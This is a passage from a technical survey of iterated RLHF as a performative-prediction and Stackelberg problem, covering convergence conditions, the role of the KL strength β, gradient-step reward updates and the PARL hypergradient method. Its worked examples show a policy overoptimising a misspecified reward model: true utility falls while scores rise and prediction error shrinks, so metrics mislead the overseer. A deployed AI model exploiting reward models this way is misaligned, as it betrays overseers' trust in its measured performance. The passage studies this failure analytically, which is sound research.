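These are worst cases, so a particular loop can converge well outside the guaranteed range. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model on 18,357 records while applicants adjusted three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivities and diverged at high ones. A variant that took one gradient step per round also converged at low sensitivities, even though every sensitivity they tried was above the theorem's limit for that method.

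### Where β enters

The KL strength affects the loop mainly through the sensitivity. Suppose that changing the reward model's parameters by one unit changes any response's score by at most $g$. If the parameters move by $d$, the scores move by at most $gd$. By the bound in the previous section, no response's probability then changes by more than $gd/(2\beta)$, and the same limit holds for any group of responses. Each comparison contains two responses, so at most $gd/\beta$ of the probability moves from some comparisons to others. If no two comparisons are more than a distance $D$ apart, the sensitivity is at most $Dg/\beta$, and the theorem guarantees convergence when

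$$\beta > \frac{D\,g\,s}{c}.$$

A large enough β therefore makes refitting converge, as long as the loss has some curvature. Nobody knows useful values of these constants for a large language model, so a developer can't use the formula to choose β. The formula does show that halving the curvature has the same effect on the guarantee as halving β.

Low curvature is the main problem for reward models. For a comparison with a score gap of $t$, the Bradley-Terry loss has curvature $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$ with respect to the gap. That is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The curvature is exactly zero in directions that only add the same offset to all of a prompt's scores. A small β can make the problem worse if it leads the policy to give nearly identical responses, because many different reward models fit comparisons between such responses almost equally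 well. Developers can restore some curvature by penalising large parameters.

Neural networks raise a further problem because their loss isn't convex in the parameters at all. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this by letting the data respond to the model's predictions, so two settings of the weights that give the same predictions count as the same model. This suits reward models, since the policy reacts only to scores. Khorsandi and colleagues improve the resulting condition to

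$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,M}{c}<1,$$

where ε measures how far the data shift when predictions change (using a different distance, the chi-squared divergence), $M$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and $c$ is now the curvature with respect to predictions. If all score gaps lie between −3 and 3, the Bradley-Terry loss has a slope of at most 0.95 and a curvature of at least 0.045. The sensitivity would then have to be below about 0.002. The proof also assumes that the set of possible prediction functions is convex, so that averaging two of them gives another one that the model can represent. Actual networks of fixed size need not satisfy this.

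### Past the threshold

When $\varepsilon s/c$ is above 1, there may still be a stable point that refitting never reaches, like the one at $y=1.11$ in the table. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable point exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the data respond smoothly to the model, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded convex set. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding a stable point becomes PPAD-complete just past the threshold of 1, even with quadratic loss and data that shift linearly. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

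Without a smooth response, there may be no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A policy with no KL penalty can respond this abruptly.

One way for an overseer to extend the range in which the loop settles is to penalise large parameters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies loops in which the next model is a fixed part plus a multiple $b$ of the current one. Adding a penalty of $\rho$ times the squared predictions to a squared loss divides both parts by $1+\rho$, so the loop converges exactly when $|b|<1+\rho$. In the one-parameter loop at β = 0.4, $b$ is −1.25, so any $\rho$ above 0.25 is enough. The penalty also moves the stable point, from $y=1.11$ to $y=0.91$ when $\rho=0.5$. Here the new point is closer to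 the peak of utility minus cost, at 0.71, but in another problem a penalty could move the stable point away from the peak.

Hardt also shows how to find the original stable point without waiting for convergence. At β = 0.4, the first three values of $w$ are 1, −0.25 and 1.3125. The second change is −1.25 times the first. This ratio gives $b$, and algebra then gives the stable value, 0.444. The method needs accurate measurements and a loop of this form, with no limits on the parameters.

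Keeping old data is a more robust remedy. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that fitting to an equal mixture of the last two rounds raises the upper limit of the guaranteed range from 1 to about 1.155, under slightly stronger assumptions. The improvement is larger in the one-parameter loop, which converges for any $k/\beta$ below 2 if the overseer sets $w$ to the average ratio over the last two rounds. If the overseer averages over all rounds, the loop converges for every positive β, because each new round has less weight than the last. At β = 0.4 the responses are then 2.50, −0.63, 1.33, 1.17 and 1.13, already close to the stable value of 1.11.

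Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that training the reward model on pooled comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives they tried. This may be partly because pooling damps swings, but it also gives the reward model more training data.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a stability result for pooled data without assuming anything about how the data respond. The overseer fits each model to all the data so far and, after $T$ rounds, deploys one of the $T$ models at random. This mixture is approximately stable in the sense that, on the data it produces, no single model would have a loss lower than the mixture's by more than about a constant times $\log T/T$. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, the pooled fits approach one half, which is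 the best prediction available. The basic version needs a strongly convex loss. For logistic loss without a penalty, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, a different update rule gives a similar rate, but the bound also grows with the number of parameters.

In RLHF, deploying the mixture would mean choosing one of the reward models at random and using the policy trained against it. Averaging the models' scores is not equivalent, because the average is a new reward model with its own optimal policy. The guarantee also covers only prediction, so a mixture of policies could alternate between two kinds of poor response even if no fixed reward model would have predicted the labels better than the ones used.

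The number of rounds matters because each one requires a full policy optimisation and fresh labels. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that finds stable mixtures in far fewer rounds and proves that no method can do much better. The proof shows that any method for finding stable mixtures could be used to minimise an arbitrary convex function with one query per deployment, so known limits on convex optimisation apply.

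### Following the policy from round to round

We can also write the same loop as a map from one policy to the next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic study this version in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their setting, a policy's behaviour changes both the rewards it faces and the transition probabilities, which describe where each action leads. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. In language-model training, each new word extends the text, so the transitions are fixed and only the reward model changes.

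Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. They subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the squared size of this measure, and λ plays much the same role as β. Repeated optimisation converges to a stable policy if λ is large enough. With fixed transitions, $S$ states, discount factor γ and rewards that change by at most $\varepsilon_r$ per unit of change in the occupancy measure, the condition is

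$$\lambda > \frac{24\,S^{3/2}\,\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The proof requires more than the theorem for prediction, because the set of possible occupancy measures changes when the transitions change. Mandal and colleagues work with the dual problem to get around this.

With ten states and γ = 0.9, λ would have to exceed 7.6 million times $\varepsilon_r$. Their experiments suggest that much smaller values can work. In a small gridworld, one agent repeatedly re-optimised its policy while others decided whether to override its moves. The others chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{sharpness}\times\text{value}}$, as a KL-penalised policy does with a sharpness of 1/β. With λ = 1, the loop failed to settle at a sharpness of 200. At a sharpness of 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and converged faster as λ rose. As the theory predicts, the agent needed a larger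 λ when the others responded more sharply.

Later papers relax the assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal, 2024) replaces the list of states with a fixed set of features, so the number of states can be infinite and the bounds depend on the number of features. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy, and finds a similar condition on λ. A reward model also depends on its previous state if developers train the old one further each round instead of starting afresh.

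### Stable points and optimal points

An overseer whose retraining converges to a stable point might still have done better with a different reward model. A stable point only has to have the lowest loss on the data it produces when those data are held fixed. An optimal point, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it itself produces. They show that for a classifier facing people who adapt to it, the optimal point is exactly the Stackelberg equilibrium.

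Their simplest example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. Under squared loss, the stable forecast is $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal one is $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, while the optimal one is slightly exaggerated because a stronger forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. An overseer who wants only an accurate reward model would have a similar incentive to steer the policy toward responses that labellers agree on, whether or not those responses are good.

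For a strongly convex loss, every stable point lies close to every optimal one:

$$\|\phi_{\text{optimal}}-\phi_{\text{stable}}\|\le \frac{2\ell_z\varepsilon}{c},$$

where $\ell_z$ limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. Since the sensitivity is at most $Dg/\beta$, a more cautious policy brings the two closer together. But the theorem measures optimality by the loss used to fit the model. In the one-parameter loop, the stable reward model predicts perfectly, so it is also optimal in this sense and the distance is zero. It still leads the policy to a response with lower utility minus cost than the best available.

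Mandal and colleagues give an example where retraining settles on a policy that gets less reward than another policy would. The policy chooses action A with probability θ and B otherwise. A gives a reward of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ and B gives $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$. B's reward is higher whenever θ is above zero, so retraining leads to always choosing B, for a reward of $\tfrac12$. Choosing A a quarter of the time would give $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$ on average, because occasional use of A raises the reward from B. They prove that, with a suitable λ, the reward lost by settling at a stable policy shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive to the policy.

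A retraining loop can even be stable from the first round. In an experiment in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for each action was the probability with which the policy already took it. The initial policy chose among four actions with equal probability, so every action had the same reward and retraining left the policy unchanged. An algorithm that accounted for the policy's effect on its own rewards found much better policies from the same start.

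### When refitting finds the true preferences

This sensitivity can be harmless. In RLHF the policy changes which responses labellers see, but it normally doesn't change which of two responses they prefer. The average Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of responses is lowest when the gap between their scores matches the labellers' log-odds. If the reward model can represent the true preferences exactly, it can match the log-odds for every pair, so seeing some pairs more often changes their weight in the average loss but not the best fit. Hardt proves more generally that even a drastic change in which inputs appear does not affect the best fit if the model is unrestricted and every input keeps some chance of appearing.

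With any positive β, the best-response policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can give. An overseer with unlimited labels therefore recovers the true preferences in one round from any starting point, apart from an offset for each prompt that doesn't affect the policy. Every later round returns the same scores. The map has a contraction factor of zero, however sensitive the data are, and the stable policy maximises true utility minus the KL penalty. This result requires preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry form, which rules out cyclic ones.

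The one-parameter loop behaves this way if the overseer uses a curve, $r(y)=ay-by^2$, instead of a line. The overseer can then find $a=1$ and $b=k$ from the utility of two different non-zero responses. The policy moves straight to the response that maximises utility minus cost, which is 0.5 for β = 1. At β = 0.4, where the line gave growing swings, it moves to 0.71 and stays there. The swings came from misspecification, the reward model's inability to represent the true utility. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found, in experiments with small neural networks, that iterated training was especially likely to collapse when the reward model had too little capacity.

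The curve doesn't help if the policy always gives the same response. Infinitely many curves pass through one observation, and so does the straight line at its stable point. That line fits every label perfectly, so an overseer who starts with it and changes the reward model only when it mispredicts will keep it, and the policy will still give too much detail. In practice, a policy can be nearly this narrow without any response having zero probability. At β = 0.1, the factor of 22,000 from the previous section applies to falls in probability as well as rises. A response that made up 1% of the reference policy's output might then appear less than once in two million responses, so no realistic set of comparisons would include it.

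Results with finite data therefore need a condition on coverage. Mandal and colleagues assume that the optimised policy visits each state-action pair at most $B$ times as often as the policy that collected the data, and the number of samples they require grows with $B^2$. For KL-penalised policies with scores between 0 and 1, the ratio between one round's policy and the next can be as high as $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

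The KL penalty at least keeps this ratio finite. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this to show that an overseer doesn't need to add deliberate exploration. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each round uses the policy that looks best under the current estimates, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$. The average shortfall per round therefore falls toward zero.

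Even with a suitable reward model and good coverage, noise keeps a loop with a fixed number of labels per round from settling completely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the loop still reaches a small region around the stable point and stays there with high probability, provided that the sensitivity is below half the usual limit. Their bound on the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional data, halving the region's radius multiplies the bound by about a thousand. Pooling helps here too, and Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for mixtures holds on average with a single new data point per round.

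Labellers' standards can also shift as they get used to the policy's style. Suppose their log-odds for any pair equal the true score gap plus half the gap under the current reward model. Hardt's analysis covers this kind of feedback, and refitting converges because that fraction is below 1. But the scores settle at twice their true size, which affects the policy in the same way as halving β.

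## Small reward-model updates against a fully re-optimised policy

In each round, the overseer can update the reward model with a single gradient step, which takes less computation than refitting it completely. The step is a small change to the parameters in the direction that most reduces the error on the policy's latest responses. The policy then re-optimises fully. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a loop of this kind in Proposition D.10 of their paper and prove that it converges, but to a suboptimal policy.

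They call the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. In the proposition, however, the policy best-responds exactly to the current reward model. In the terms used so far, the policy is therefore the follower, and the overseer is the leader, which updates in small steps.

### From many dimensions to one

There is one prompt, and a response is a vector $y$. The reward model is linear, with score $w\cdot y$, and the policy always gives a single response. It pays a cost of $\beta\|y\|^2/2$ for moving away from the reference response at zero. True utility is a bell-shaped peak around a target response $y^\circ$:

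$$U(y)=U_{\max}\,e^{-\tau\|y-y^\circ\|^2}.$$

A larger τ makes the peak narrower. The policy maximises $w\cdot y-\beta\|y\|^2/2$, so its best response is $y=w/\beta$. The overseer observes the utility of that response and takes one gradient step of size η on half the squared prediction error:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,w_t+\eta\,\big[U(y_t)-w_t\cdot y_t\big]\,y_t.$$

The weight decay λ shrinks the parameters by a fixed fraction each round. The correction points along $y_t$, because a linear model's score for a response changes fastest when the parameters move in the direction of that response. Since $y_t$ is a multiple of $w_t$, $w_{t+1}$ is too. The updates can therefore rescale the parameters but never move them off their initial line. If the initial parameters point slightly away from the target, training never corrects the error.

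Let $\hat u$ be the unit vector in the starting direction, and write the response as $y=r\hat u$. Here $r$ is a distance along the line and no longer a score. Substituting $w=\beta r\hat u$ reduces the whole loop to one number:

$$r_{t+1}=r_t\big(1+F(r_t)\big),\qquad F(r)=\frac{\eta}{\beta}U(r\hat u)-\eta r^2-\lambda.$$

The policy moves outward when $F$ is positive and back when $F$ is negative. Without weight decay, it stops where $U(r\hat u)=\beta r^2$. The right-hand side is the reward model's score for the response, so the loop stops when that score is correct.

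Let $C$ be the distance from the reference response to the best point on the line. The proposition assumes that $F$ is positive from 0 to $C$. Beyond $C$, utility falls while $r^2$ keeps growing, so $F$ decreases and crosses zero exactly once, at some $r^*$ greater than $C$. The proposition also assumes that η is small enough for $r(1+F(r))$ to increase with $r$ up to $r^*$. A policy that starts below $r^*$ then moves outward every round without passing $r^*$, so it converges to $r^*$.

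### Past the best point

For a numerical case, take the peak utility of 10, τ = 0.3, β = 0.2 and the target (2, 2, 2, 0, …) from the linear simulation in the same paper. Let the starting direction be 30 degrees away from the target. The best point on the line is then at $C=3$, its squared distance from the target is 3, and its utility is $10e^{-0.9}$, or 4.07. Without weight decay, the limit solves

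$$4.07\,e^{-0.3(r-3)^2}=0.2\,r^2,$$

which gives $r^*=3.94$ and a utility of 3.11. If we also subtract the policy's cost, the limit is worth 1.56, compared with 3.23 at the best point on the line by that measure, $r=2.77$.

The policy passes the best point because the linear reward model can only correct an underestimate by becoming steeper. At $r=3$, the model predicts a utility of 1.8, while the true value is 4.07. When the overseer raises the score to correct this, the model steepens and pushes the policy further out, even though going further now lowers utility.

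With η = 0.005 and a start at $r=2$, the policy reaches the best point in round 7, where utility is 4.07. By round 20, utility has fallen to 3.13, while the policy's score on the reward model has risen from 1.82 to 3.09 and the prediction error has shrunk from 2.25 to 0.04. An overseer who watched only the scores and errors would see steady improvement. The policy is overoptimising against a reward model that underestimates its responses throughout.

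The overshoot depends on β. In this example, the assumption that $F$ is positive up to $C$ holds only if β is below 0.452, so the proposition in effect assumes that the policy optimises the reward model strongly enough to overshoot. The table shows where the recursion settles for other values of β. Its last column gives the largest step size at which the limit is stable, derived below.

| β | Limit $r^*$ | True utility there | Largest stable η |
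|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.99 | 1.24 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 3.94 | 3.11 | 0.030 |
| 0.452 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 1.71 |

If β is too large, the policy stops short of the best point, and it loses more utility this way at β = 1 than by overshooting at β = 0.2. Weight decay can also pull the limit back. With β = 0.2 and η = 0.005, a decay of 0.057 per round would place the limit exactly at $r=3$. To choose the right β or decay rate, the overseer would need to know the shape of true utility.

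### How large a step the loop tolerates

The proposition requires η to be "sufficiently small" without giving a number. The following threshold is our own calculation from the recursion, without weight decay. Close to the limit, each round multiplies the remaining deviation by the slope of $r(1+F(r))$ at $r^*$. Differentiating, and using $U(r^*\hat u)=\beta r^{*2}$, gives

$$1+r^*F'(r^*)=1-2\eta\,r^{*2}\big[1+\tau r^*(r^*-C)\big].$$

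Small deviations die out if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means

$$\eta<\frac{1}{r^{*2}\big[1+\tau r^*(r^*-C)\big]}.$$

For β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.0304. The proposition's second assumption holds only for η below half the threshold, 0.0152, because the proof requires the policy to approach the limit from one side. When η is between 0.0152 and 0.0304, the policy overshoots the limit and comes back. The table shows $r$ for one step size in each range.

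| Round | η = 0.005 | η = 0.025 | η = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 2.55 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 3.36 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 4.05 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 3.86 | 4.47 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 3.99 | 2.79 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 3.91 | 4.16 |
| 7 | 3.01 | 3.96 | 3.55 |
| 8 | 3.18 | 3.93 | 4.40 |

At η = 0.005 the policy reaches 3.48 in round 10 and 3.93 in round 20. At η = 0.032, just past the threshold, it ends up alternating between 3.57 and 4.22. At η = 0.04 it stays between about 2.8 and 4.5 but shows no sign of settling. With much larger steps, the policy diverges. At η = 0.1 it goes from 2.00 to 4.21, 2.25, 4.98 and then −4.21, which is on the opposite side of the reference response from the best point. Four rounds later it is at about 560.

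We can also read the recursion as a partial refit. If the overseer changed the reward model along the line until it matched the latest label exactly, the policy would move to $T(r)=U(r\hat u)/(\beta r)$. One gradient step moves it part of the way:

$$r_{t+1}=r_t+\eta r_t^2\,\big[T(r_t)-r_t\big].$$

The fraction is $\eta r^2$, which is about 8% near the limit when η = 0.005. The threshold corresponds to a fraction of 47%. Small steps make this loop converge, but full refitting doesn't. It sends the policy from 2 to 7.5, then to 0.006 and then to 241.

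Small updates can't stabilise every loop. Suppose a full refit multiplies a small deviation by $m$, so that moving a fraction $a$ of the way multiplies it by $1+a(m-1)$. If $m$ is negative, as in this example, the full refit overcorrects, and a small enough $a$ makes the deviation shrink. If $m$ is above 1, the data reinforce whatever the reward model already predicts, and the deviation grows for every positive $a$. With several parameters, small deviations die out for small enough $a$ if every eigenvalue of the refitting map at the stable point has a real part below 1.

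*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding worst-case result for one gradient step per round. In the notation of the previous section, a suitable constant step size guarantees convergence if $\varepsilon s/c$ is below 1. At or above 1, there are problems in which no sequence of step sizes leads to convergence. The threshold is the same as for full refitting because the worst cases include self-reinforcing ones. Both results require a strongly convex loss. The loss in Proposition D.10 has no curvature at right angles to the current response unless the overseer adds weight decay, so the result for gradient steps doesn't cover it. The loop still converges because it never moves in those directions.

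Re-optimising a language model after every label would take a lot of compute. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare deploying a new model after each sample with collecting several samples and taking several gradient steps before deploying. In RLHF, each deployment would be a full policy optimisation. In their experiments, immediate deployment generally did better when the deployed model had a weak effect on the data, and waiting did better when the effect was strong. Their theory also shows that waiting can greatly reduce the number of deployments, but it requires more samples.

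For loops past the threshold, *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves chaos in a related setting, where linear predictors push outcomes in the opposite direction to their predictions. The learners use multiplicative gradient updates, and the results cover both one learner and many. The process converges if the learning rates are small enough. For any fixed learning rate, strong enough feedback makes it formally chaotic, meaning it has cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. In a simulation with one learner, the chaos persisted when the learner estimated its gradients from samples of 10 or 100. The stable point in this model is also optimal, so the learner only needs a better step size, whereas in Proposition D.10 a better step size only takes the policy more reliably to a poor response.

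Farina and Perdomo prove a guarantee for mixtures of models that holds even when the loop cycles. They show that it also covers gradient descent with suitable step sizes and any convex loss, in which case the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. This would not improve the outcome at $r^*$, where the reward model already predicts perfectly.

### Responses that leave the line

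The fixed direction is the most artificial feature of the example, because it depends on the policy giving exactly one response. Gauthier and colleagues justify the quadratic cost as the limit of a KL penalty when the policy is a normal distribution whose variance they fix and then shrink towards zero. If the variance were optimised too, it would not shrink to zero. With a standard normal reference policy and a linear reward model, the best response is a normal distribution with mean $w/\beta$ and variance 1 in every direction, so the overseer would see responses on all sides of the line.

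Even a little scatter changes where the loop can settle. Suppose that responses have mean $\mu=w/\beta$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Averaged over these responses, the overseer's gradient step without weight decay is η times

$$\big(\bar U-w\cdot\mu\big)\,\mu-\sigma^2w+\sigma^2\kappa\,(y^\circ-\mu),$$

where $\bar U$ is the average utility and κ is a positive number that depends on μ. (This is also our own calculation.) The last term comes from responses closer to the target scoring better than those further away, and it turns the reward model towards the target. The step can be zero only if μ is a multiple of $y^\circ$, so every stable point now lies on the line through the target. With very little scatter, the turning is slow because its speed is proportional to $\sigma^2$.

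Random responses correct the policy's direction, but the policy still overshoots the target. The best point on the line through the target is at a distance of 3.46, where utility reaches its full value of 10. For a very small σ and β = 0.2, the loop settles at a distance of 4.99, where utility is 4.98. This is better than a utility of 3.11. The overshoot remains because the linear model keeps getting steeper until its prediction is right, and by then the policy is well past the target.

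Having only one prompt matters for a similar reason. Several prompts whose best responses point in different directions would give a shared reward model information about more than one line. Keeping old labels would also help, because the overseer in the proposition learns from the latest response and then discards it. The same paper's capacity and data-retention experiments, discussed later, are relevant to the choice of a linear model and to the discarding of old labels.

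Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a bound on loss without these restrictions. The overseer refits the reward model to all past comparisons, and the policy is the random KL-penalised optimum. Kang assumes that the candidate reward models include the true one, and that under every candidate the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The total expected loss from choosing the response that the reward model ranks highest then stays below a fixed bound, however many rounds there are. The reward model can therefore finish learning which response is best while the policy's other probabilities are still changing.

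Kang's simulation used six possible responses and β values of 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The average loss from the top-ranked choice fell almost to zero well before round 100. The simulation is a favourable case, because Kang searched through candidate problems until one had a clear best response for every context. The bounds also weaken quickly as β falls. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a bound for general preferences that contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

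With a linear reward model, more data would not remove the conflict between predicting utility accurately and getting the best behaviour from the policy. The overseer could set $w=\beta y^\circ$, which is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, …) in the example. The policy would then respond with the target and earn the full utility of 10. But this reward model predicts a utility of only 2.4 for that response, so an overseer who corrects prediction errors would immediately change $w$. To keep this $w$, the overseer would have to judge a reward model by the behaviour it produces.

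## An overseer who anticipates the policy's response

To improve a reward model step by step, an overseer who anticipates the policy's response has to know how changing the reward model affects the overseer's objective once the policy has reacted. The derivative that measures this effect is called the hypergradient. Several groups have built algorithms on it and proved, under strong assumptions, that the overseer's gradient shrinks towards zero. How good the result is depends on the overseer's objective, and the one usually chosen has a serious flaw.

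### Deriving the hypergradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters, $J(\phi,\theta)$ its training objective (average score minus the KL penalty) and $\theta^*(\phi)$ its best response. At the best response the policy can't improve by a small change, so

$$\nabla_\theta J\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big)=0.$$

This holds for every reward model, so the left-hand side stays at zero as φ changes. The reward model affects it both directly and through $\theta^*$. Differentiating therefore gives

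$$J_{\theta\phi}+J_{\theta\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-J_{\theta\theta}^{-1}J_{\theta\phi}.$$

The subscripts stand for second derivatives. $J_{\theta\phi}$ measures how a change in the reward model tilts the policy's objective, and $J_{\theta\theta}$, the Hessian, measures how sharply that objective curves. The sharper the curve, the less the policy moves. If the Hessian is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this derivative exists near the current point. Putting it into the leader's two-part derivative gives the hypergradient:

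$$\frac{df}{d\phi}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\phi}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,J_{\theta\theta}^{-1}J_{\theta\phi}.$$

In the one-parameter loop, the policy maximises $wy-\beta y^2/2$. The Hessian is −β and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response moves by 1/β for each unit of $w$. Suppose the leader wants to maximise utility minus the policy's cost, $y-ky^2-\beta y^2/2$. Its hypergradient is then

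$$\frac{1-2ky-\beta y}{\beta}.$$

At $k=0.5$ and $β=0.4$, where refitting diverged, the hypergradient is zero at $w=0.286$. The policy then responds with $y=0.714$, which maximises utility minus cost at 0.357. At $y=1.11$, the stable point that refitting failed to reach, utility minus cost is only 0.247. If the leader starts at $w=1$ and moves by 0.1 times the hypergradient each round, the policy's first four responses are 2.50, 0.94, 0.74 and 0.72.

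A leader that anticipates the policy's response still needs to take small steps. If it moves by $a$ times the hypergradient, the loop converges only when $a$ is below $2\beta^2/(2k+\beta)$. This limit is 0.229 at β = 0.4 and 0.018 at β = 0.1. It falls with β because a less cautious policy reacts more strongly.

As in the multi-dimensional example, the reward model that leads to the best behaviour predicts badly. At $w=0.286$ it predicts a utility of 0.204 for a response whose true utility is 0.459, and an overseer who refitted it would more than double $w$. To find this point, the leader needs the slope of true utility at the current response, so it must be able to evaluate true utility both there and at nearby responses.

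### Guarantees when the policy best-responds exactly

Fiez and colleagues define a local version of the leader's optimum, the differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the follower is at a local optimum, the leader's hypergradient is zero, and the second derivative of the leader's objective, including the follower's reaction, meets the condition for a strict local optimum.

They then study a leader who follows noisy estimates of the hypergradient while the follower best-responds. The noise must average to zero, and the hypergradient must be bounded and change at a limited rate. The leader's step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the follower's Hessian is invertible everywhere, the leader converges with probability one to a local Stackelberg solution, though the noise may determine which one. A second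 version of the result requires the Hessian to be invertible only near a particular equilibrium, but the leader must start close to that equilibrium.

This result also holds in general-sum games. When the follower best-responds exactly, the leader climbs a single fixed function, $f(\phi,\mathrm{BR}(\phi))$, so small uphill steps cannot cycle. The weaker general-sum guarantee mentioned earlier, convergence to an attractor that may not be an equilibrium, applies when the follower takes gradient steps of its own.

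In a zero-sum game, the response term vanishes. The leader's payoff is $-J$, and the follower's best response already makes the gradient of $J$ zero, so $\partial f/\partial\theta$ is zero there too. An overseer who takes small steps and ignores the policy's reaction would therefore move in the same direction as one who anticipates it. RLHF is not zero-sum, so the term usually matters.

Even in a zero-sum game, the follower's reaction can determine whether a resting point is optimal for the leader. Suppose the leader chooses $x$ to minimise $-x^2/2+2xy-y^2/2$ and the follower chooses $y$ to maximise it. If $y$ stayed at 0, the leader could lower the function by moving away from $x=0$ in either direction. But the follower answers any $x$ with $y=2x$, which turns the function into $1.5x^2$, whose minimum is at 0. So $x=0$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Conversely,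 Fiez and colleagues prove that every stable differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

If the follower always has a single best response, a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as good for the leader as any Nash equilibrium. This classical result applies to the leader's global optimum, but an algorithm that climbs the hypergradient may stop at a worse local optimum.

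### PARL: the reward model as leader

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, applied this approach to learning from preferences. They criticise earlier methods for fitting the reward model to a dataset as if the policy had no part in producing it. Their leader instead maximises

$$f(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w;\phi)-r(y_l;\phi)\big)\Big],\qquad \pi_\phi=\mathrm{BR}(\phi).$$

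This is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, averaged over the pairs that the best-responding policy would generate. In PARL a response is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's movements, and its score is the sum of the rewards for each step. Writing $\ell$ for the log-likelihood of one label, the gradient is

$$\nabla f=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\,\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y,y')\big].$$

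A refitting overseer would follow only the first part, which improves predictions for the current pairs. The second part changes which pairs the policy produces, and computing it requires the Hessian.

The algorithm, A-PARL, holds the reward model fixed while the policy takes $K$ gradient steps. It then estimates the hypergradient at the resulting policy, updates the reward model once, and repeats this for $T$ rounds. The analysis makes four assumptions:

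- The leader's gradient changes at a limited rate as the policy's parameters change.
- Rewards are bounded and change at a limited rate with φ.
- The policy's probabilities change at a limited rate with its parameters, as do the first and second derivatives of its log-probabilities. The first derivatives are also bounded.
- For every reward model the policy has a unique optimum, and its objective satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which says that the squared gradient is at least some fixed multiple of the shortfall from the optimum. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian stays at least a fixed distance from zero.

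Under the PL condition, gradient ascent converges to the optimal value at a geometric rate, even if the objective isn't concave. The eigenvalue condition is much stronger. At a maximum, no eigenvalue of the Hessian can be positive, so all of them must lie below the gap around zero. Eigenvalues change continuously with the parameters, so if the condition holds everywhere, they can't cross the gap. They are therefore negative everywhere, and the objective is strongly concave. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) likewise describes PARL as needing a strongly convex lower level, which is the same condition stated for minimisation.

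A strongly concave objective falls without limit as the parameters grow, which an average of bounded rewards can't do, so strong concavity can hold at most on a restricted range of parameters. Assuming a unique optimum is also restrictive, because PARL's policy objective has no KL penalty and tied responses would allow more than one.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla f(\phi_t)\big\|^2\le\frac{C}{T}$$

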